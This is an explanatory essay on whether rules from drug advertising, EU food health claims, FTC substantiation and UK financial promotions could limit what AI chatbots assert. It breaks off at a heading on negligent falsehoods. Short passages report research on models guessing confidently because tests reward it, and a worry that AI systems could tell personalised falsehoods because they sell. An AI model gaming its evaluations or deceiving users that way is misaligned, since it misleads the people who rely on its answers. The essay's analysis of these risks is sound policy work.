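# Pre-approved and substantiated claims as a model for limiting what AI systems assert

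## What it means to limit speech to approved or substantiated claims

A member of the public can ask a drug company, a fund manager or a general-purpose chatbot whether a product works. In the United States, the drug company's answer must be consistent with the drug's labelling, which is the text about uses, effects and risks that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves with the drug, and must present the risks in fair balance with the benefits. In the United Kingdom, the fund manager's answer must be fair, clear and not misleading. If it falls short, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the advertising of most financial services, can fine the firm or ban the promotion. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini can discuss the same drug or fund, but no regulator currently holds its answer to either standard.

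In medicine the gap is partly deliberate. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* quotes Marty Makary, who ran the FDA in January 2026, as saying of software that simply provides information, "we're not going to outrun that lion." Makary said the agency would not shut down a service like ChatGPT over one inaccurate result, though it would guard against major safety problems. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile dispute that the gap exists in law. They argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health falls under the FDA's existing powers because people will predictably use it for diagnosis, however OpenAI markets it.

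British financial regulation covers particular activities, such as advising on investments or promoting them, and general-purpose chatbots have so far stayed mostly outside it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, reports that about 26% of people trust such chatbots for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. It recommends that the FCA reconsider where the boundary of regulation lies.

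Even where rules on claims apply, most drug advertisements, most UK financial promotions and nearly all ordinary advertisements reach the public before any regulator has looked at them. The speaker must instead meet certain conditions beforehand, and faces penalties for not meeting them.

### The basic terms

A claim is a statement that someone can check against evidence. For example, "These nasal strips reduce the sound of snoring" is a claim, but "You'll love them" is not, because no test would settle it.

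Advertisers are responsible for the claims they imply as well as the ones they state. An implied claim is something an audience reasonably takes from a message that doesn't state it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices most advertising in the United States, gives the example in its guidance on health products of an advertisement reporting that 90% of cardiologists take a certain vitamin. Even if the percentage is true, readers will probably conclude that the vitamin is good for the heart, and the seller needs evidence for that as well.

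The net impression is what a message as a whole leads a reasonable person to believe. Another of the FTC's examples is an advertisement for a supplement called "Cold Away", which has pictures of people sneezing and a line about keeping a healthy nose and throat in winter. The advertisement as a whole implies that the supplement prevents colds, even though no sentence says so.

A disclaimer does not always correct a false impression. The FTC describes an app whose sales page promises to clear up acne, while a line just below, in the same type, says the app is for entertainment and is not a treatment. FTC staff regard that line as worthless because it contradicts the promise. Chatbot companies also rely on disclaimers. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI does not expressly promise to diagnose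 anyone.

Substantiation is evidence that the speaker must hold before making a claim. A company that advertises a supplement as lowering cholesterol without a study to support the claim breaks US law on the day the advertisement runs, even if a trial the next year shows that the supplement works. The FTC (1984) set out this rule in a policy statement but kept the discretion not to act against such a company. Good studies can also support a claim that later work shows to be false.

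In US law, commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction, and the Constitution protects it less than other speech. A television advertisement for a prescription drug is a standard example, according to the FDA interview *Keeping Drug Advertising Honest and Balanced*. A pharmacologist who writes in a newspaper that the same drug works is not proposing a sale, and the FDA has far less power over that article.

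A chatbot's answer is usually more like the article than the advertisement, because the user asked for it and the company behind the chatbot does not sell the drug. This is probably the largest legal obstacle to applying advertising rules to AI in the United States. It may shrink if, as Mills expects, chatbot companies adopt referral arrangements and paid placement, since some answers would then start to resemble promotion.

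### Three requirements behind the word "pre-approved"

People use "pre-approved" loosely for all of these regimes, and the word covers requirements that work quite differently.

Approving a claim means that someone with authority accepts it before anyone may use it. Drug labelling works roughly this way, and so does the European Union's positive list of health claims for food, which forbids any claim not on it. The approval covers the content of the claim, and companies write their own advertisements around it. The FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that the agency does not require pre-approval of drug advertisements "except in rare instances". Companies normally send the FDA a copy when the advertisement first runs.

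A substantiation rule requires the speaker to have evidence for a claim, so the same sentence can be lawful from a company that ran a trial of its product and unlawful from a rival that did not. The FTC does not approve health claims in advance, and no one outside the company has to examine its studies until a dispute arises.

Britain restricts who can communicate financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements, made in the course of business, to engage in investment activity. According to the FCA's *Approving financial promotions*, a business without authorisation may communicate one only if an authorised firm has approved it or an exemption applies. The approving firm must confirm that the promotion meets the FCA's rules and is accountable for the result.

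An authorised firm can also issue its own promotions, and is then responsible for them. The person who approves a promotion may therefore work for the same firm as the person who wrote it. Clearcast's *NOG. 14. Financial services, products & investments*, guidance from the body that clears British television advertisements, notes that the authorised person is usually the advertiser's own compliance officer. "Approved" here means that a firm has accepted responsibility for the message and the financial risk that comes with it, not that an independent expert has found the message true.

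Claim approval, evidence requirements and sign-off would require very different things of an AI company. For claim approval, somebody has to write a list, and engineers have to make sure the system asserts only what is on it. An evidence requirement needs no list, but the company must be able to show what supported each statement when the system produced it. Sign-off could leave the engineering entirely to the company, as long as a solvent firm agrees to take responsibility for mistakes.

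### How a generated answer differs from an advertisement

Lawyers can review every word of an advertisement before it runs, and the text stays the same each time it runs. A chatbot has no fixed text to review because it generates each answer with a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of writing to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Given a question, the program computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so two people who type the same question can get different wording and sometimes different content. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this variation and the open-ended range of requests as the differences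 between these systems and conventional medical software.

Nothing in that loop checks a statement against the world. Suppose a drug's labelling supports its use for seizures in adults who already take another medicine. "It reduces seizures" is shorter and more ordinary than the full version, so a chatbot may well be more likely to produce it, and will sound just as confident. But that sentence also implies that the drug works in children and that it works alone, neither of which the labelling supports. Current chatbots often search for documents or work through a problem before they answer, which helps, but the same process still produces the final wording.

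Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace plausible falsehoods to two stages of a model's development. During initial training, ordinary statistical pressure produces errors wherever the model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts. The errors then persist because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to score well will guess. If each wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, the same guess would earn 0.2 − (0.8 × 0.25) = 0 on average, and declining to answer would score better than any guess with a lower chance of success. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the established tests are scored, because adding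 a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

How far an AI system can be limited to substantiated claims is in dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. It also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence tracks how often they are right. These findings are compatible because the proof does not rule out a system that is dependable on a narrow set of questions and declines the rest. Good calibration can help such a system decline at the right times.

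A chatbot's false claims can be harder for a regulator to find and correct than an advertisement's. A false sentence in an advertisement can mislead everyone who sees it, but competitors, journalists and officials see it too. If a chatbot gets one answer in a thousand wrong and a million people ask, about a thousand people receive a false answer in private, and probably not all the same one. That is far fewer people than a false national advertisement could mislead, but there is no single text to withdraw. The FCA's ordinary remedies, such as asking a firm to change an advertisement or write to the customers it may have misled, also depend on somebody having found the error.

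Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, worry about a worse case, in which one system tells personalised falsehoods to millions of people because those falsehoods happen to sell. But they also say that companies can monitor an AI system much more closely than a human sales force and can automate much of the checking.

British rules already treat conversations as impossible to approve in advance. Under the FCA's *COBS 4.10 Approving and confirming compliance of financial promotions*, a firm must not approve a promotion that someone will make in a personal visit, a telephone call or any other "interactive dialogue". A chat with an AI system looks much like interactive dialogue, and Mills wants the FCA to work out how its promotion rules apply to such chats.

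*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that invites comments and changes no policy. According to Lenz, FDA staff are considering an assessment modelled on the way doctors train, qualify and are periodically re-evaluated. They may also accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Under this approach, the agency would approve the device rather than each statement it makes. Lenz objects that the paper gives manufacturers no guidance on how to specify what a device with varying outputs should do, and without that specification there is nothing to test the device against.

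### Four views and the questions that divide them

Proposals for governing what AI systems assert fall into roughly four groups. The first would allow a system, in fields such as medicine, to assert only claims that an authority had already accepted. The second would allow a system to assert anything for which its operator already held adequate evidence. The third would require a competent firm to approve what the system tells people and take responsibility for it. The fourth would leave answers unrestricted and rely on courts and regulators to deal with harm after it occurs.

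Makary's remark about the lion comes close to that last position, and Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) defends it by arguing that competition will sort good tools from bad. Acting on harm is also, more or less, what happens now. In July 2026 CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covered a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Evans and colleagues would judge statements by their content rather than their effects, partly because tracing harm to a particular sentence is slow and expensive. They propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that a present-day AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Their proposal is closest to the position that claims need evidence.

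Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether claim rules keep false claims down in the industries that already have them. If drug companies and fund sellers break the rules freely, there is little to copy. Another is whether the rules also suppress true and useful claims because speakers fear penalties or the cost of compliance (the chilling effect). A third is how misleading messages get past the rules, given that a series of accurate sentences can still leave a false net impression. The remaining questions are whether anyone can hold a language model to approved claims when it composes every answer afresh, and what happened when organisations tried limiting their chatbots to approved content.

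## The case for approving each claim first: drug labels and the EU health claims list

American drug regulation and European food law come closest to allowing only claims that an authority has accepted. In both cases, buyers usually cannot tell from using the product whether the claim was true.

### From the trial to the advertisement

A company that wants to sell a new prescription drug in the United States runs clinical trials, then sends the FDA the results and proposed labelling text. According to FDA guidance (2018), reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the particular conditions of use in that text, such as the disease, the patients and the dose, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks under those conditions. If the approved use is severe asthma, the company cannot promote the drug for mild asthma, where patients have less to gain and may suffer the same side effects.

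The labelling then sets the limits of the company's advertising. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription Drug Advertising* forbids an advertisement to recommend or suggest any use that is not in the labelling. An advertisement meets the fair balance requirement if it covers side effects and contraindications (reasons why a patient should not take the drug) in depth and detail comparable with its claims of benefit. The regulation lists 20 ways in which an advertisement is misleading and another 13 in which it may be. These include citing a finding of "no significant difference" as proof that two drugs are equivalent, and presenting results from laboratory animals as though they showed something about patients. A misleading claim in one part of an advertisement still violates the regulation even if another part states the risks truthfully.

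Companies send the FDA a copy of each new advertisement with Form 2253. FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic and Non Electronic Format* classes this as a reporting requirement, so companies do not have to wait for a reply. A company that wants the FDA's opinion in advance can submit a draft for comment. If the FDA accepts the draft and later changes its mind, it must give the company reasonable time to correct the advertisement before taking action.

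### What the FDA sees in advance

The FDA does not approve most advertisements in advance because Congress limited its power to require this. The U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices* bars the agency from writing regulations that require prior approval of an advertisement's content, "except in extraordinary circumstances". The FDA's rules describe such a case, in which the agency or the company has learned that a drug may kill or seriously injure people, the medical literature has not widely reported the danger, and the company has failed to produce an adequate plan for publicising it after the FDA told it to. The approval requirement ends once the danger is well known. The FDA rarely uses this power, according to RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a handbook from a professional body for regulatory specialists.

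Drugs with accelerated approval face a stricter routine. The FDA can grant this approval based on an early indicator, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Promotional materials*, the company must submit all promotional material it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval while the FDA is still reviewing the drug. Later material must reach the agency at least 30 days before use. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the FDA reasoned that inappropriate promotion could easily upset the balance of benefit and risk for a drug approved on such indirect evidence. But the FDA said it intended only to require submission, not to approve the materials.

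The U.S. Code allows the FDA to require companies to submit television drug advertisements 45 days before broadcast. The agency can recommend changes but can require very few, mainly the disclosure of a serious risk. Snow and Levy (2026) report in *Bipartisan Push for FDA “Pre-Review” of DTC Drug Ads* that the FDA never wrote the rules to put this power into effect, though many companies submit storyboards voluntarily. In March 2026, Senators Dick Durbin and Roger Marshall urged the agency to start requiring submission because they worry that some companies treat penalties after broadcast as a cost of doing business.

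Advance review can miss a misleading impression that appears only in the finished product. Snow and Levy describe an advertisement for AbbVie's migraine drug Ubrelvy, featuring the tennis player Serena Williams. The FDA had reviewed a storyboard in which several hours seemed to pass between the dose and the relief, but the finished film left out that gap. In 2024 the FDA objected that the advertisement implied fast relief from a single dose, when only about 19% to 22% of trial patients were free of pain within two hours. An AI system that assembles its answers from approved statements could fail in the same way, because nobody would have reviewed the assembled answer.

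### Testing a claim against the labelling

The FDA does not intend labelling to record everything known about a drug, and it doesn't. A company may therefore give information about an approved use that the labelling leaves out, if that information is consistent with the labelling. The FDA judges consistency by three factors, and a claim must satisfy all of them. The claim must not conflict with the labelling on the disease, the patients, the dose or the directions. Acting on the claim must not increase the potential for harm beyond what the labelling reflects. The directions in the labelling must be enough for someone to use the product safely and effectively in the way the claim suggests.

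One of the FDA's hypothetical examples involves two drugs for arthritis in dogs. Under Drug A's labelling, vets should leave a gap before switching a dog to another medicine, because the two may interact. Drug B's labelling has no instructions on switching, but its maker tells vets that they can move dogs straight from A to B.

- **Conflict with the labelling:** possibly none, since Drug B's labelling does not address the switch.
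- **Potential for harm:** higher, because a dog switched without a gap faces a risk that Drug B's labelling does not describe.
- **Adequate directions:** missing, because a vet who reads Drug B's labelling will find nothing about the danger.

The claim fails. A program that searched only Drug B's labelling for a contradiction would probably have allowed it. To catch the error, the program would also need Drug A's labelling and a way to identify it as relevant.

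A claim can also pass this test and still mislead. In another of the FDA's examples, a trial compares each of two asthma drugs with a placebo. Both work, and the first shows a numerically larger improvement, but the researchers did not design the trial to compare the drugs with each other. If the first drug's maker advertises it as superior, the claim is consistent with the labelling because it concerns the approved use in the approved patients, but it is misleading because the trial cannot support it.

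Claims of this kind do not need evidence as strong as the FDA demands for approval. The evidence must be scientifically appropriate and statistically sound, and the company must describe the evidence's limits. If a study is too weak to support a claim, the company cannot make the claim, even if it discloses the weakness. With adequate data, the maker of an antidepressant could say that patients improved within two weeks even if the labelling reports only the result at the end of the trial. American drug promotion therefore combines approved claims with related claims for which companies must hold their own evidence.

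Regulators may object to a statement about a drug's approval even when it is true. In early 2026 the FDA objected to a video that credited a diabetes injection with "the most FDA-approved uses" in its class, saying this implied the drug was better than its rivals. The law firm Sidley criticises the decision in *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026), noting that the agency accepted a very similar claim for the allergy drug Zyrtec in 2005. Sidley also mentions experiments by FDA staff with a fictitious drug. Comparing the number of approved uses led people who saw a video to think the drug worked better, but the researchers found no significant effect for print. The FDA's concern is therefore plausible, though the evidence for it is thin.

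### Sharing evidence about unapproved uses

American doctors can lawfully prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved. But anything the manufacturer says about such a use may count as evidence that it intends to sell the drug for that purpose, which requires approval.

FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) lets companies send doctors and other health professionals published material on an unapproved use, such as a journal article or clinical guideline, along with their own summary. The company must disclose what readers need to judge the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence. If it follows the guidance, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication, on its own, as proof of a new intended use. The FDA also does not expect the company to submit a copy when it first uses the communication.

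The January 2025 version relaxed an earlier draft. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses*, the information must be scientifically sound but no longer has to meet a separate test of clinical relevance. Companies still have to keep it apart from ordinary promotion, for instance on separate web pages. The policy does not cover presentations that try to persuade with jingles or celebrity endorsements (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Clarifies Enforcement Policy Around Communications of Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses*, 2025). In March 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as "not for current implementation" because the White House budget office had not yet ruled on its paperwork requirements.

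The policy depends on knowing who will receive the information. A company can send an article to a cardiologist and keep it out of a television advertisement. A general-purpose chatbot usually has only the user's word that they are a cardiologist, so an AI version of the policy would need a way to check credentials. Without one, the chatbot would have to give doctors the same restricted answers as everyone else.

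### The plan to end "adequate provision"

Regulators must also decide how much risk information has to accompany a claim. A printed drug advertisement must include a "brief summary" of the risks, which is often long. A broadcast advertisement must state the major risks but can leave out the full summary if it makes "adequate provision" for people to get the labelling elsewhere. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) traces the rule to 1969. Television advertising became practical only in 1997, when the FDA explained that companies could meet the rule by sending viewers to sources such as a website or a toll-free number.

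The Trump administration wants to remove this option. President Trump ordered action on drug advertising in September 2025, and in July 2026 the FDA's plan appeared on the federal regulatory agenda, with a proposed rule due in December. In mid-November, *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026) still described the plan as in its early stages. Publishing a proposed rule would only open a public comment period, so the existing rule stays in force for now.

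Officials call adequate provision a loophole that lets companies withhold vital safety information. Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) reported that the administration insists the change "does not constitute a ban". Latham & Watkins expect something close to a ban in practice, because several pages of dense text will not fit into a 30- or 60-second ad and longer slots would cost too much. Levy and Wasserstein (2026) add in *Coming Soon* that the FDA itself once advised companies to tell consumers the most important risks rather than all of them. That advice was for print, where readers can take their time, and it seems at least as sensible for television.

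A chatbot that had to recite every listed side effect with every answer would run into the same difficulty. But unlike television, a chatbot can give the main risks first and the rest when the user asks. Health Law Advisor notes that the health department's fact sheet on the advertising crackdown lists "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions" among the things the department plans to oversee.

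### The European register

The purest positive list is the European Union's register of health claims for food, which Regulation 1924/2006 created. Under the regulation, a health claim is any statement or suggestion that a food, or something in it, affects health. A company needs authorisation before making one, even if it has excellent studies.

An applicant sends its evidence to a national authority, which passes it to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food. EFSA's scientists assess whether the applicant has defined the food or ingredient precisely enough, whether the claimed effect is beneficial, and whether evidence from human studies establishes that the food causes it. After EFSA publishes its opinion, the European Commission drafts a decision, the member states vote on it, and the Commission enters the result in a public register. The Commission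 can also consider factors other than the science. It refused several claims about glucose and energy that EFSA had found to be supported, because governments were advising people to eat less sugar.

Each authorised claim comes with conditions of use. A seller may state that beta-glucans, a type of fibre in oats and barley, contribute to the maintenance of normal blood cholesterol levels. A portion of the food must contain at least 1 gram of them, and the seller must tell customers that the benefit comes from eating 3 grams a day. Sellers can adjust the wording if it means the same thing to consumers. A seller who replaces the authorised vitamin C claim, "contributes to the normal function of the immune system", with "boosts your immunity" promises more than the authorised wording does.

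For the first round of assessment, member states collected about 44,000 claims already in use, and the Commission merged them into 4,637 entries. By mid-2011 EFSA had assessed 2,758 of these. Another 1,548, on plant substances, were put on hold, and applicants withdrew the remaining 331. In 2012 the Commission authorised 222 claims. Because many entries were much the same, these covered nearly 500 of them, or about 18% of those assessed. Later applications had brought the total to about 260 by 2020.

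The low success rate suggests that sellers had been making many health claims without evidence that would convince an independent panel. It does not prove that four out of five claims were false. EFSA rejected many because the applicant had not defined the ingredient properly or had not supplied suitable human studies.

The United States also approves food claims, but only a much narrower class of them. Under a 1990 law, a food label can link a food or nutrient to a reduced risk of disease if the FDA finds "significant scientific agreement" behind the link. The agency has authorised about a dozen such claims by regulation, including one on calcium and osteoporosis. Following a free-speech ruling, it also tolerates some claims with weaker evidence if they carry qualifying language. "Calcium builds strong bones" needs no approval in the United States because it mentions no disease, but in the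 EU it would need a matching entry in the register.

### Applying the model to AI

Nobody prominent appears to have proposed a register of the medical statements a chatbot may make. Martin and Peile want the FDA to regulate ChatGPT Health, but as a device. Durbin and Marshall want earlier review of television advertisements. The argument for approving an AI system's claims one by one therefore has to rest on regulators' reasons for doing something similar with drugs and food.

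The FDA makes the central argument in its 2025 guidance. It says Congress required review before marketing after a series of public health tragedies, because later remedies could not be the only protection when people would already have taken unsafe or ineffective treatments. The agency adds that evidence for one use of a product does not guarantee that it is safe or effective for another. This system is meant to prevent the kind of leap a chatbot makes when it applies a finding about adults to children.

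The case for prior review is especially strong for useless treatments, because the people who take them rarely complain. Most colds clear up within a week or two, so someone who takes a worthless remedy on a chatbot's advice will usually recover anyway, and may well recommend it to friends. A system that waits for evidence of harm would miss this case, whereas a panel that examined the trials beforehand could have rejected the claim.

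Central review also takes little expert time per answer. If experts spend 500 hours on one claim and a million people then ask about it, that is less than two seconds of expert time per person, for a judgement that hardly any of them could have made alone. The company behind the chatbot is not an ideal judge either, because it has an interest in its product looking helpful. An approved list would also simplify the engineers' task, because checking whether an answer matches an entry and its conditions is hard, but easier than checking whether the answer is true.

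An AI system could also use refused claims. The European register gives the reasons for each refusal, so a system with access to it could tell a user that EFSA had examined a claim and found the evidence insufficient. If the system said nothing, the user might assume that nobody had examined the claim. A strict list of approved claims would have to explicitly permit answers about refused ones.

The biggest weakness of an approved list is how little it covers. The European process took years to produce 222 claims about food, while chatbot users ask about all kinds of symptoms and drug combinations. Many also want to know what they should do themselves, and approving a general claim does not settle how it applies to someone with three other conditions. Pre-approval looks most suitable for common questions that have stable answers and where a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as those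 about maximum doses and known drug interactions. FDA-approved labelling already contains text that a system could use for many of these. A system limited to approved claims would mostly have to decline other questions.

### Whether approval lags too far behind the science

An approved text can go out of date between revisions. Defenders of approval reply that delaying true claims is partly the point, since the wait also holds back false ones until somebody has checked them. They can also point out that the system delays some information less than the rest. Companies must keep their labelling accurate, and the FDA lets them distribute certain new safety warnings as soon as it receives the proposed change, before it has finished its review. News of a benefit generally has to wait longer, although companies can share some of it early in scientific exchanges with doctors or in claims about approved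 uses that are consistent with the labelling.

This is a good reply where a company has a reason to update the text, but it is much weaker for old drugs. Once a drug's patents have expired and cheap copies dominate the market, a company that pays for trials of a new use will share the reward with its competitors, so it may never apply. Congress has acknowledged the problem, and the U.S. Code now allows the FDA to start updating the labels of certain generic drugs itself when the approved text does not reflect new evidence or an accepted medical use. This power covers only drugs whose original version has lost its approval for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Many other old labels can stay out of date because nobody has a financial reason to revise them.

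A register for AI would need a public body with the money and the duty to reopen old entries, because waiting for companies to apply would leave the same gaps. Revisions would at least reach users quickly, since a chatbot that checks the register for each answer could use a revised entry the day it appears, while a printed leaflet can stay in a medicine cabinet for years after the labelling changes.

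## The case for requiring evidence before speaking: advertising substantiation

Under an evidence rule, a company can make a new claim as soon as it has good evidence, without applying to anyone or waiting for an out-of-date register to be updated. It has to drop the claim when better evidence contradicts it. The drawback is that regulators usually see the claim after the public does, and must then decide whether the evidence was good enough. The FTC and American courts have been working out how to make that decision since 1972.

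### From Pfizer to the 1984 policy statement

Pfizer sold a sunburn treatment called Un-Burn and advertised that it stopped the pain of sunburned skin. FTC lawyers objected that the company had no scientific basis for this claim, according to Quimbee's *In re Pfizer, Inc.* Buyers could hardly check the claim themselves, because sunburn stops hurting without treatment.

In July 1972 the FTC ruled that a company may not make a product claim without a reasonable basis, even if the product turns out to perform as advertised. A 1973 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, describes this as a shift from responding to complaints of falsity and fraud towards challenging unsupported claims directly. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalls that the ruling moved the burden of proof in false advertising cases, so that FTC lawyers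 could ask a company how it knew its product worked instead of having to prove that it didn't.

The FTC based the Pfizer decision on its power to stop unfair practices. By 1974 it was also treating the lack of a reasonable basis for a claim as deception, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011). The FTC explained in its 1984 policy statement that a company making an objective claim also implies that it has good grounds for the claim, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none.

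Even a true claim can be unlawful if the company misled people about having grounds to make it. Evidence gathered after the claim was made can't undo that, though it may persuade the FTC to impose a narrower order or not to sue at all. The agency may also use new results to judge whether apparent gaps in the original evidence mattered.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends first on what its advertisement conveys about the evidence. If the advertisement includes a phrase such as "tests prove", the company must hold at least that level of proof. Otherwise the FTC considers six factors:

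- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

A company that advertises a child's car seat as safe in a crash at 30 miles per hour would find that claim hard to defend without crash tests, because it can test a few seats and a false claim could kill a child. A simple workshop check would probably be enough for a claim that paint dries in two hours, because if the claim is wrong, somebody just has to wait longer before hanging a picture. The benefits of a true claim can also count in favour of accepting less evidence, especially where the ideal study would be very expensive.

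The UK code for non-broadcast advertising similarly requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence before they publish claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry-funded body that enforces the code, can treat a claim as misleading if the advertiser lacks adequate evidence. It cannot impose fines, so it mostly relies on getting advertisements changed or withdrawn.

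### POM Wonderful and the evidence for health claims

By 2010 the juice company POM Wonderful, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on research and sponsored over 100 studies. Between 2003 and 2010 they advertised that pomegranate products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

Judge Srinivasan's opinion in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015) describes a small study in which ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank pomegranate juice for a year, while nine others drank none. A measure of plaque fell by up to 30% in the juice drinkers and rose by 9% in the others. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 participants, later found no statistically significant difference between juice and a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure for years, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009, without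 mentioning the larger trials.

The FTC judges such advertisements in three steps. It first identifies the claims that at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take from the advertisement. It then determines whether those claims are false, misleading or unsupported, and finally whether they matter to someone deciding whether to buy.

At the second step, the FTC distinguishes between claims that a product works (efficacy claims) and claims that science has shown it to work (establishment claims). A company that advertises "This juice protects your heart" needs a reasonable basis under the six factors, while one that advertises "Medically proven to protect your heart" needs evidence that would satisfy scientists in the relevant field. If the advertisement mentions two clinical trials, the company must have them.

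The commissioners found that POM had made both kinds of claim and that both required randomised controlled trials. These trials assign people by chance to the treatment or a comparison group, so a difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment. POM objected that such trials cost too much for a food company. The court replied that POM needed them because of the claims it had chosen to make. A company without a trial can make a more limited claim and disclose the weakness of its evidence.

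The disclosure has to be clear, though. In a 2010 advertisement in *Playboy*, POM called its studies "preliminary" and "promising", but it described their results so favourably that the commissioners thought these words made little difference. They suggested that plainly stating that the evidence was inconclusive might have worked.

The FTC's order against POM required "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. For claims about general health benefits, this meant studies of a kind the profession accepts as giving accurate and reliable results, sufficient in quality and quantity to show that the claim is true. For claims about disease, the evidence also had to be sufficient in light of all the relevant research, and the commissioners required at least two randomised controlled trials.

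The court upheld a requirement for one trial but struck down the blanket requirement for two. It reasoned that a single large, well-run trial might convince every expert in the field, and that a ban on mentioning it could keep useful, true information from people with a serious disease. FTC staff had wanted to go further and require POM to get FDA approval before claiming that any product treats or prevents a disease, but the commissioners declined.

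### When a company tests before it speaks

Canadian companies have argued on free-speech grounds that, because the law already bans false claims, it need not punish companies for true claims they failed to test. In 2006 Canada's Competition Tribunal refused to apply the country's testing requirement to Gestion Lebski because the government had offered almost no evidence to justify the requirement. The tribunal still ordered the company to pay a penalty for false claims. In a 2008 case the government did present evidence, and the tribunal upheld the requirement.

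The economist Kenneth Corts, who testified for the government in the 2008 case, analyses the question with a mathematical model in *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims* (2013). In the model, a company is unsure whether its product is good. It can pay for a test that reveals the answer, but buyers can't see whether it did.

Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its claim is true, *G* the extra profit it makes if buyers believe the claim, and *c* the cost of the test. *F* is the expected penalty for a false claim and *S* the expected penalty for an untested one. An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Compared with making no claim, the company's expected profit is:

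- *G* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *S* if it makes the claim without testing
- *pG* − *c* if it tests first and makes the claim only after a good result

The company will test if testing is at least as profitable as making the claim untested and as staying silent. This requires *c* to be at most (1 − *p*)(*F* − *G*) + *S* and at most *pG*. The two penalties together must also be at least *G*, or a company with a bad test result would make the claim anyway.

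For an invented example, suppose that a believed claim is worth $100,000 and a test costs $20,000. The expected penalty is $150,000 for a false claim and, where the law also requires evidence, $30,000 for an untested one. The company's expected profits are then:

| Chance that the claim is true | Test first | Claim untested, with only false claims banned | Claim untested, with evidence also required |
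|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30,000 | $25,000 | −$5,000 |
| 90% | $70,000 | $85,000 | $55,000 |
| 99% | $79,000 | $98,500 | $68,500 |

When the law bans only false claims, only the company with a 50% chance of being right tests first; the two more confident companies don't. A company that is 99% sure of its claim sees only a 1% chance of being penalized for falsehood, so the penalty has little effect on its decision. The expected penalty for a false claim would have to rise to $2.1 million to make that company test. A $20,000 expected penalty for untested claims would also make it test, because it would face that penalty for skipping the test however confident it was.

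An AI company whose chatbot is usually right is in much the same position as the confident company. It may reasonably expect any given answer to be true, so penalizing only false answers gives it little reason to check each one.

Corts (2014), in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, also finds that society can sometimes gain more from letting companies make untested claims than from making them pay to learn the truth. But the model assumes that buyers understand an untested claim may be wrong and discount it by the right amount. Someone reading a chatbot's confident answer about their medication is unlikely to judge it that accurately.

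### What AI companies say about their products

The FTC has already applied the evidence rule to AI companies' advertising, though not to their systems' answers. In September 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output matched the work of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell past subscribers about the limits of the service. The order bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

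Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC attributed the gap to the tool having been trained to classify academic writing, although Workado had told customers that the training covered a much wider range of material. Even a sound test on academic papers would not have supported an accuracy claim about blog posts.

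These cases give regulators some indirect control over what chatbots tell people. If a company advertises that its health assistant is 95% accurate, the FTC can ask for the tests behind that figure without a new rule for AI. But the company can avoid such a request by not advertising a figure.

### Negligent falsehoods and a legal duty of truth

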